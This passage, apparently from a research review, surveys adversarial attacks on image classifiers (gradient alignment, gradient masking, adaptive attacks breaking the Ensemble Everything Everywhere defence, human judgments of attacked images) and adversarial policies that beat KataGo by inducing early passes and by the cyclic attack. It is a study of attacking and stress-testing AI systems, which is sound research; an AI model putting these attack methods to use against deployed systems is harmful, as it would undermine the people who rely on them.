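| ResNet-18, adversarial training at 8/255 | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Vision transformer, directions from class averages | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Vision transformer, directions from a diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer, adversarial training at 8/255 | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

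These are large gains for networks that never saw an attack in training. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version beat adversarial training, with robust accuracy of 43.53% against 28.30% for changes of up to 4/255. Raising λ made the attack images look more like the target classes and also raised robust accuracy. The extra term also helped networks that already had robust training. It raised the robust accuracy of one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 43.54% to 45.78%.

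The same results contain a counterexample, though. Ganz and colleagues judged that the vision transformers trained on class averages had better-aligned gradients than the ordinary one. Yet under changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.17%, about the same as with ordinary training.

Their attacks were strong but not adaptive, meaning that none was designed for networks trained in this way. They ran AutoAttack and seven attacks from Foolbox, a public software library. One of AutoAttack's four attacks searches at random without using gradients, which gives some protection against gradient masking. But these networks learned to produce prescribed gradients at the images where an attack starts, so an attack designed around that fact is an obvious test for them.

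Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with a useful control in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a network to match the gradient of the correct class's score to a target picture, and they penalized the gradient's length. They made the target pictures from the gradients of an adversarially trained network, which they cleaned up by averaging over 50 noisy copies of each image and setting small values to zero. In the control, they randomly shuffled the pixels of every target, which kept the same values but destroyed the picture.

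| Target picture | Handwritten digits, changes of up to 0.2 | CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 9.32% | 0.01% |
| Shuffled | 54.36% | 1.87% |
| From an ordinary network | 55.98% | 1.84% |
| From an adversarially trained network | 66.92% | 14.25% |

On the digits, a meaningless target produced about 78% of the total gain, presumably mostly because of the penalty on gradient length. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the gain depended on what the target showed. Another test on the digits also suggests that length is not the whole explanation. As Noack and colleagues shuffled more of each target's pixels, the trained networks' gradients became shorter, but robust accuracy fell.

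It is harder to say whether the good targets helped because people can read them or because they came from a robust network. A student network that copies the gradients of a robust teacher may inherit some of its robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that averaging makes the teacher's gradients more readable without making the teacher more robust, and that it raised the student's result on CIFAR-10 from 8.2% to 14.25%. On digits with changes of up to 0.25, the student even outperformed its teacher, by 41.22% to 32.07%. This is decent evidence that the student did more than copy. But an averaged gradient also contains information about the teacher's behavior all around an image, so the student may have had more to copy. Noack and colleagues tested with 40 steps of projected gradient descent and three random restarts, and again did not use an adaptive attack.

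Both experiments support the claim that pushing a network towards aligned gradients usually makes it more robust than ordinary training does. They are weaker evidence about a network that someone else has built, because an observer who sees a natural-looking attack doesn't know how the network came to produce it.

### How far the attack had to go

Attacks that turn a cat into a dog change the image much more than those used to test robust accuracy. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained four CIFAR-10 networks, each against a different limit: changes of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps on the 256-level brightness scale. They then attacked the networks with changes of up to 32 steps. The resulting images often resembled other classes, with cats becoming dogs, frogs becoming deer and trucks becoming cars. The same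 attack on an ordinary network produced noise. The gradients of all four networks followed the objects in the photographs, including those of the one trained against changes of only 1 step.

| Largest change in training | Accuracy without attack | Changes of up to 4/255 | Changes of up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
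| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, the most weakly trained network was right only 4.53% of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues used ten attack steps, so a stronger attack would probably lower all these figures.

A simple approximation shows why the pictures and the percentages can come apart. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival. The attacker has to bring it down to zero. If the margin changes at a constant rate along the gradient, the shortest change that does so has length

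$$\lVert\delta\rVert\approx\frac{m(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert}$$

Suppose two networks have the same margin of 1 and gradients that point in the same direction, but the gradient has length 1 in the first network and length 10 in the second. The first network's answer changes after a step of length 1, and the second's after a step of length 0.1. An attacker who continues to length 20 gets the same picture from both. That picture shows which direction changes the network's answer, but robust accuracy depends on how far the attacker must go before the answer first changes.

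The weakly trained network is somewhat robust, since it kept 34.33% accuracy at a limit where the ordinary network had almost none. Aligned gradients may be a fair sign that a network resists very small changes, but they don't establish whether it resists changes of the size that matters for a given threat model.

The image an attack starts from also matters. When Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, a network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognisable picture in any class. So a network with about 5% robust accuracy can produce convincing pictures in one test while a far more robust network produces none in another.

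### Alignment rises and then falls

Srinivas and colleagues found that alignment doesn't always rise with robustness, so even a careful measurement of alignment is not a reliable substitute for attacking the network. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, described earlier, the gradients' resemblance to those of a diffusion model first increased and then declined as robust training got stronger. This happened with all three training methods they compared. A set of networks trained on small ImageNet pictures showed the same decline at high strengths.

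They divide the range into three regimes, according to how a network reacts to changes that keep an image realistic (on the manifold) and changes that do not (off it):

- Weak robustness: the network is accurate, but it still reacts strongly to off-manifold changes, and its gradients look like noise.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: the network has become much less sensitive to off-manifold changes, while it reacts to on-manifold changes about as much as before. It remains accurate, and its gradients are at their most recognisable. The name refers to the best possible classifier, which the network resembles in this respect.
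- Excessive robustness: the network has also stopped reacting to on-manifold changes, including those that turn one kind of object into another. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less recognisable.

An example with invented numbers shows one way alignment could rise and fall like this. By the theorem described earlier, alignment depends on the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. Suppose the gradient of a weakly robust network has length 2 off the manifold and 1 on it. The off-manifold share is then 4/5, or 80%. If stronger training reduces the off-manifold part to 0.2 and leaves the on-manifold part unchanged, the share falls to 0.04/1.04, or about 4%. If still stronger training reduces both parts to 0.1, the share rises to 50%, even though the network is now less sensitive to changes both on and off the manifold.

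So the same alignment score can belong to two very different networks, one on each side of the peak. But "robustness" in this experiment means insensitivity to random changes, which differs from robust accuracy. A network that always answers "cat" is completely insensitive, but on CIFAR-10 it is right only 10% of the time, with or without an attack. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so the steep drop in ordinary accuracy in the excessive regime must eventually lower robust accuracy too. Srinivas and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should not try to make a network more robust than the best possible classifier.

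Their weak regime does not necessarily conflict with the recognisable gradients that Aggarwal and colleagues saw after very light adversarial training. The two groups trained their networks differently, and the point at which gradients count as "aligned" depends on who or what judges them. Aggarwal's group looked at pictures, while the other group used a network-based score to compare gradients with a diffusion model.

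### The case of Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan published a defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, and made the inference from natural attacks to robustness an explicit hypothesis. Their Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis holds that if people can usually make sense of the attacks on a model, the model is also robust.

Their defence has two parts. The first imitates human eyes, which make tiny involuntary movements and see most of the visual field at low resolution. It makes four copies of each CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, adds noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour, and stacks the copies into a single input that the network learns to classify.

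The other part relies on the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, its earlier layers still mostly represent a dog. So they attached separate predictors to many layers and combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The rule prevents one extremely confident predictor from determining the result.

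Take three invented predictors and two classes. An attacker has completely fooled predictor A, which gives "dog" a score of 0 and "car" a score of 20. Predictor B gives 4 and 1, and predictor C gives 5 and 1. A plain average gives "dog" 3 and "car" about 7.3, so the attack succeeds. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from both of its scores:

| Predictor | Dog, original | Car, original | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted |
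|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Median | | | 0 | −3 |

Next, it subtracts the highest value in each class's column, which changes nothing here because both highest values are already 0. Finally, it takes the median for each class, or a value at a fixed rank when the predictors are layers of a single network. "Dog" wins 0 to −3, so the attacker has to fool a second predictor.

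Without adversarial training, the defence reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. With light adversarial training it reached about 78% and 51%, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported as 5 and 9 percentage points better than the best earlier results. The scores and the attack images seemed to confirm each other. An attack towards "cat" produced something like a cat, and an attack that started from a blank image could produce a recognisable object. Fort's essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* presented the work as progress on a small version of the problem of aligning AI with people.

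Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked ordinary pretrained networks that had no defence, including CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They searched for each attack as a sum of changes at several resolutions. This alone made the attacks look like recognisable objects instead of noise, and it turned the networks into simple image generators. That result should have weakened the case for the hypothesis, because these networks had not been made robust. The defended network takes in each image at several resolutions, so some of the coarse, smooth shapes in its attack images may have come from that design and not from robustness.

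In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues argued in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence mostly hid its weaknesses. The re-examination, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, is the later, corrected version of that paper. They looked for gradient masking in two ways. First, they examined the loss surface, which is how the loss changes as one moves away from an image. On a smooth surface, the gradient at one point is a good guide to what happens a little further away, but on a jagged surface it describes only the immediate surroundings, so an attack that follows it wanders or stalls. Second, they ran unit tests, small checks in which the tester knows beforehand what a working attack should achieve. If an attack fails such a check, a high robust accuracy measured with it is very little evidence that the classifier is robust.

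They traced the masking to the defence's randomness and to its way of combining predictions. In the invented example, the median for "car" comes from predictor B, so its gradient shows the attacker how to fool B but not C. As the attack proceeds, a different predictor can supply the median, and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker and counted it as a strength. But it slows down an attack that follows gradients whether or not a small change to the image would fool the classifier. Random noise makes the attack harder still, because it makes the gradient vary for reasons unrelated to the object in the picture. Attackers commonly reduce this variation by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

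Zhang and colleagues then added standard adaptive techniques step by step. In the corrected results, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 61.8% to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to about 14% on CIFAR-100. They used 100 test images, so sampling error alone could move the final figures by six or seven percentage points either way, which is small compared with the drops of 51 and 34 points.

Their first version reported even lower figures, close to zero, because of a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and was supposed to keep every pixel value within 8/255 of the original image, but each round measured that limit from the previous round's output. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and found changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20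 rounds they could reach 160/255, enough noise to obscure the picture. Zhang and a co-author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

Looking at the attacked images would have been a good way to catch this bug, since the excess noise was clearly visible. The first version of the attack could not count as a break of the defence at 8/255, because that noise went outside the threat model. The corrected attack stayed within the threat model and still removed most of the measured robustness.

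Fort raised two further objections. First, Zhang and colleagues had attacked a demonstration model. A stronger version, built on all 54 layers of a larger network, kept more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test with a properly limited adaptive attack, though this is still well below the 48% originally reported. Second, Fort argued that some of the remaining failures were reasonable. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels. Like the model, most people took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If many failures were of this kind, the robust accuracy figure would understate the model's robustness. But two selected images can't show how common such failures are, and a short list of answers makes it easier for people to agree with the model.

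Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net as a precedent. This earlier defence deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. It also had interpretable gradients, and adaptive attacks defeated it as well.

### Do the two improve together?

These cases show that natural-looking attacks and low robustness can occur together, but a few examples can't show how the two are related across models. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied this relationship in 283 ImageNet models from about a decade of research. For each model and each of 1,000 photographs, they searched for the smallest change that altered the model's answer, and took two separate measurements.

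Linsley and colleagues measured the size of each attack, as the L2 length of the change to the photograph, and where the change fell. For location, they used maps from an earlier project in which people had marked the parts of the same photographs that matter for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or the wheels of a car. They computed the rank correlation between each attack and the corresponding map. A positive value means that the attack concentrates on the parts people use.

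More accurate models generally took larger attacks to fool, but those attacks overlapped less with the human maps. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the size of the attack needed and −0.53 with overlap. The most accurate model in the study, at 89.57%, tolerated changes about as large as adversarially trained networks did, but its overlap score was −0.15, which means that attacks on it tended to avoid the parts people look at. A much less accurate model, at 78.98%, had an overlap score of 0.38. Someone who judged progress by whether attacks targeted meaningful parts of the object would have concluded that models were getting worse, even though the attacks needed to fool them were growing.

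The attack was rather weak because it used only three steps of projected gradient descent for each size tried. It can miss smaller changes that would also work, and it may miss more of them in some types of network than in others, so the sizes are best read as upper limits. But Linsley and colleagues got a similar correlation, 0.72, when they limited the change to each pixel value instead of the total length, and they saw the same pattern in a very small test with a slower, stronger attack. The overlap score also measures only where an attack falls, so static on a monkey's face scores well even if nobody would call it natural.

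Two groups of models did not fit the pattern. Adversarially trained networks had high tolerance and moderate overlap but were relatively inaccurate. The second group was 14 networks trained to match their gradients to the human maps, a method close to that of Ganz and colleagues except that the targets came from people. Attacks on these networks overlapped with the maps more than attacks on any others. Fooling one of them took an average change of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained network of the same general design, but the gradient-matched network was 14 percentage points more accurate. As in the earlier experiments, training for alignment also made the networks somewhat more robust. Among networks trained only for accuracy, larger attacks did not overlap more with the maps.

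Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, asked more broadly whether models that resemble human and animal vision are harder to attack. They compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests. Some benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, some compare its answers with people's, and others measure its performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, using perturbation limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. These limits are much smaller than usual because most ordinary models would score close to zero at 8/255, which would make them hard to compare.

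Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy (a correlation of about 0.36). Similarity to human answers explained 7.1% at the smallest limit and had no statistically significant relation to robust accuracy at the other two. Performance on the distortion tasks and others like them explained the most, up to 27%. Many individual benchmarks of human-like behaviour were negatively related to robust accuracy at the two larger limits.

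A few benchmarks did much better than the averages, particularly those about texture and shape. One type tests whether a model identifies an object by its outline when the texture suggests something else, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It makes sense that relying on outlines would make a model more robust, since small pixel changes can disturb a texture more easily than an outline. But among 106 benchmarks, about five should pass the usual significance test by chance alone, so these links need confirmation on new models.

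Neither study asked people to judge the attack images, so they provide evidence about the wider idea that human-like vision and robustness go together, and less direct evidence about what a single attack image reveals. Hoak and colleagues also encountered gradient masking. They had to drop seven models whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. Earlier work had reported that such models were more robust than ordinary ones, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that masked or altered gradients had inflated those results.

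## What happens when attacks begin to fool people too?

Bartoldson and colleagues showed people every image that fooled their best CIFAR-10 classifier, to see whether people made the same errors. Their forecasts had suggested that classifiers of this kind would never reach 100% robust accuracy, and they wanted to know why.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

When they began, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71%, although ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. One possible explanation was that nobody had trained a large enough network on enough images. To test this, they carried out more than 200 training runs, varying the size of the network and the number and quality of computer-generated training images. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from these quantities. For generated images of perfect quality it is

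$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. For a network with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, the size of their best one, the first two terms are about 0.06 and 0.10. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but 0.48 remains. A second fitted formula converts loss into robust accuracy:

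$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to the predicted ceiling on robust accuracy, about 90%. Approaching it would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the H100 chips then used for AI training.

Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends the curve by a factor of several hundred million. The ceiling also depends on the formula. Another version they fitted has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which converts to about 87% in the same way. The exact height of the ceiling is therefore less certain than the flattening of the curve.

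### The 2,629 images that defeated the best network

Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong under attack. It got about 630 of these wrong even without an attack, because its ordinary accuracy was 93.68%.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 images. For each one, they chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the originals. On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25% below their score on the originals. This means they also got more than one in ten of the originals wrong, which is unsurprising for pictures only 32 pixels wide.

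GPT-4 was right on 44.12% of the attacked images, though the attack had targeted the network and not GPT-4.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. They describe two kinds of invalid image:

- A deceptive image shows an object of the wrong class, and the network and most of the people give it the same wrong label. An attacked horse may look like a dog, for example. These made up 39% of the invalid images, or about 280.
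- An ambiguous image shows no object clearly. The attack has warped the animal or blended it into the background.

Only the deceptive images are shared errors in the strict sense, and they account for about 11% of the network's failures.

To estimate how well people would do on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right. They then recalculated the scores without the invalid images.

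| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images after removing the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

The invalid images made the network look worse than it was. By the usual measure, it failed on 26.29% of the test images, but in more than a quarter of those failures the panel could not reliably recognize the original object either. A network that classified images exactly as people do would also lose points on these images. Further gains in robustness might then barely raise the score, and people could wrongly blame the network rather than the test.

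The network was one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers ever trained, but about 72% of its failures were on images whose original label the human panel could still recognise. Removing the images that the panel could not recognise raised the network's score by less than six points and did not narrow the gap between the network and people.

The estimated human score of 90.46% is very close to the predicted ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues take each as support for the other. The agreement is suggestive, but the ceiling is a prediction about networks far larger than any yet trained, while the human score depends on images made to defeat one particular network. An attack on a more robust network might alter different images, or alter them more convincingly, which could change the human score.

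### How far to trust a panel of three

Three people are too few to represent human vision, and these three were familiar with the project. They knew the images had been attacked and may have learned to look past the usual distortions, which would have raised their scores. They may also have begun to distrust the most obvious interpretation of an image. The web page showed them their scores and how often they agreed with the network, so they could adjust their answers as they went along. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others could check the results.

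The rule for validity is also generous. If all four labellers guessed at random among ten classes, at least two would be right about 5% of the time. If each narrowed an image down to two animals, one of them correct, and then guessed, at least two would be right 69% of the time. Some of the 1,902 valid images may therefore have been hard to recognise. The average labeller got about 83% of them right, compared with about 14% of the invalid ones, so the rule did separate two very different groups, though only roughly. A larger panel with no stake in the result, labelling attacked and ordinary images in mixed order, would give a more reliable estimate than 72%.

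### Do attacks on robust networks fool people more?

The study of the 2,629 images did not include attacks on an ordinary network for comparison. Earlier experiments with larger pictures help fill this gap.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten ordinary networks at once. They blurred each picture towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail people would miss. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps on the 256-level scale, enough to be noticeable. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

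Noise of any kind makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned the attack pattern upside down before adding it to the picture. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. In another test, people had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, a picture of an aeroplane might be altered towards "dog", and people would choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the label the attack was aimed at more than half the time, so the pattern influenced what they saw as well as spoiling the picture. But with unlimited time, people could generally still see the original object.

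Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that changes designed to mislead networks influence people, even changes that a viewer might dismiss as a flaw in the image. But a change can slightly influence people's choices without making most of them see a different object.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared four versions of the same network, one ordinary and three adversarially trained against changes of L2 length up to 1, 3 or 10. The researchers attacked each version and showed the resulting pictures to a total of 119 people. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose among nine kinds of animal.

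Attacks on the ordinary network barely affected people. When the attacks had length 30 and were made on the network trained on attacks of length 3, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the total change, had no such effect. Results were much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so being rushed does not explain people's errors.

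This is strong evidence that robust training can make attacks more effective on people. An attack of length 30 is small by some standards. Spread evenly, it would shift every colour value by about 8% of its range. Random changes of that size don't change people's answers, and two different photographs are typically about 130 apart. But 30 is ten times the limit used to train that network, far outside the range in which it had learned to resist attack. Disrupting people also took a change about twice as large as disrupting the network to the same degree.

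Training a network to be more robust did not always make attacks on it more effective on people. Attacks on the network trained at 3 affected people more than attacks of the same size on the networks trained at 1 and 10. Reznik and colleagues also found no reliable link between robust accuracy and agreement with people among their 17 additional robust classifiers.

The answers offered in an experiment can make people and networks seem to share more errors than they do. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, re-examined reports that people can guess which label a network will give to an adversarial image. Agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, helped by a short list of answers. When the researchers controlled for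 such factors, agreement fell close to chance. This is a reason for caution about Elsayed's two-choice task. Gaziv's results are harder to explain this way, because people saw the same nine choices whether the attack came from an ordinary or a robust network.

These studies also differ in whether the attack fooled people or changed what the picture showed. Elsayed and colleagues say their attack fooled people, because the same viewers could have found the right answer with more time. The panel for the 2,629 images had unlimited time, so when most members still saw the wrong animal, the attack had arguably changed what the picture showed.

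### When a network ignores a real change

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when it ought to change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an attack that exploits this. Let f(x) be the network's label for an image x, and 𝒪(x) the label that people would give it. The attacker looks for an altered image x* such that

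$$\lVert x^*-x\rVert\le\varepsilon,\qquad f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\ne\mathcal{O}(x)$$

In words, the change stays within the limit and people see a different object, but the network gives the same answer as before. People must still be able to recognise something in the altered image, so an unreadable smudge does not count.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. For each image, their program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it as closely as the limit allowed. A limit of 0.4 on a scale from black (0) to white (1) lets an attacker turn black pixels dark grey and white pixels light grey, which is enough to redraw much of a digit. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. At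 the 0.4 limit, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of those altered by hand.

One of the networks they tested came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer. On 100 digits altered by the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answer matched what people now saw only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits it matched people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the answer would stay the same, and on many of these digits the answer should have changed.

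Training against larger changes made the problem worse. On digits altered enough that people read them differently, an undefended network agreed with the new reading 51% of the time when changes were limited to 0.4. A defence called Binary-ABS, which had a measured robust accuracy of 60% at that limit, agreed 8% of the time.

A simplified version of their theoretical example shows how such a network can still do well on ordinary tests. Suppose that the true class depends only on the sign of one feature, which is either +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, always +1 or −1, has the same sign as the first in 95% of the available data. An attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.6, which is enough to turn +0.5 into −0.1 and change the true class, but can only reduce +1 to +0.4. A classifier that relies entirely on the second feature therefore has a robust accuracy of 95%, even though the attacker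 can change the true class of every example. Neat, standardised datasets may contain features like this. In the digit collection, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8.

A measure of change that matched human judgment would help, if it always counted images of the same class as closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had one could label a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it.

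In 2020 they thought this trade-off was not yet visible on harder image datasets, because networks were not robust enough on them. But they thought some CIFAR-10 defences trained against changes of up to 32/255 might already be too insensitive. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that the problem now matters at the usual limit of 8/255. To score 100% on their attacked test set, a network would have to label pictures as "horse" when most people see a dog.

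Looking at successful attacks can't reveal this failure, because they include only images that changed the network's answer, not those where the answer should have changed but didn't. As a network becomes too insensitive, the attacks that still succeed may look more and more natural, while more of its mistakes count as successes for the network. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies larger changes that leave a network's label the same, and describes it as an open question whether defences against small changes help with these.

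### Image benchmarks in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers. It reports a best robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and an average of 53.44% for the 98 models in that category. The leading model has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%, about six points below the best ordinary classifier.

This record comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified the 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues without retraining it. The method averages each internal feature over the training images. When the network later processes an image, the method replaces any value close to a feature's average with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*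 (2026) still ranks the unmodified network first, apparently because it does not count this modification.

The gain is only 1.57 percentage points, and it warrants some caution because the method could cause some gradient masking. The output is constant within the range of values that the method replaces, so the gradient there is zero. AutoAttack's random search offers only partial protection against this masking.

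These leaderboard scores still treat the original label as correct for every attacked image. Some newer studies check attacks with people, but for purposes other than confirming the label. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a way to test whether people can tell that an image has been modified. A photograph of a horse altered to look like an untouched photograph of a dog could pass such a test, even though the label "horse" would no longer fit.

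*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) comes closer to checking validity. Six people labelled pictures covered with geometric masks, choosing among ten classes with no time limit. They were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, so the objects were still recognisable, and a model that failed on them was making a mistake people seldom made. But the check used 25 pictures at each level and covered one type of attack, not the small pixel changes used for the CIFAR-10 scores.

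Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing invalid images from the CIFAR-10 test. AutoAttack alters each image differently for each network, so a fixed list of images to remove would not be enough. The attack on one network may make a horse look like a dog to people, while the attack on another leaves the same horse easy to recognise. A fair comparison would need people to label the attacked images again for every new network, which costs far more than running AutoAttack.

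## Did attacks on Go programs become more natural after patching?

In the board game Go, the final score shows whether an attack succeeded, while judging an attack on an image classifier can take a panel of people. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers repeatedly attacked KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, including after they and its developers had added defences. Their results show how the attacks changed and the resources each one required.

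The approach grew out of *Adversarial Policies* (2020), in which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoids that competed against each other. The attackers won by behaving oddly rather than playing well, but their opponents played below human level and may have lost because they weren't very good. KataGo was a harder test because it plays far better than people do.

### The game and the program

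In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group comes off the board. A group with only one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores points for their stones on the board and the empty territory they surround.

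KataGo has a neural network that, given a position, assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. The network learned by playing against itself. Before each move, KataGo also searches through possible continuations, and each search step is called a visit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that without search, the best 2022 network played like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits, it played better than any human.

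To attack KataGo, the victim, they trained a second, much smaller network, the adversary, by having it play against KataGo. The victim's parameters stayed fixed, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

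Under the threat model, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters or follow its gradients, so gradient masking could not have protected it. They also tracked how much computation they used, because anyone can beat a program by training a better one for longer. If the adversary beat KataGo but lost to amateurs whom KataGo could beat, that would be a sign that it had found a specific weakness.

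### Passing too early

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass. It took one corner of the board and left stray stones in the large area KataGo controlled. Human players would usually agree that such stones are dead and count the area for KataGo. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, an area with enemy stones in it counts for neither player. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

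Against KataGo without search, this attack worked 99.9% of the time, and training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a winning margin of about 135 points, when KataGo was one move from losing by about 86. A little search stopped the attack. At 16 visits, even a more computationally intensive version that simulated KataGo's search won only 8% of games.

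Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo with a fixed rule that forbids it from passing until its only remaining moves lie inside completely safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the patch created a new weakness in standoffs known as seki, where passing is often the right move because whoever moves first loses stones. The patched program could not pass, and another adversary learned to set up these standoffs.

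### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the original training against the patched program, the adversary learned the cyclic attack. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. If KataGo doesn't react in time, the adversary captures the ring and wins the game.

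This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched 2022 network at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

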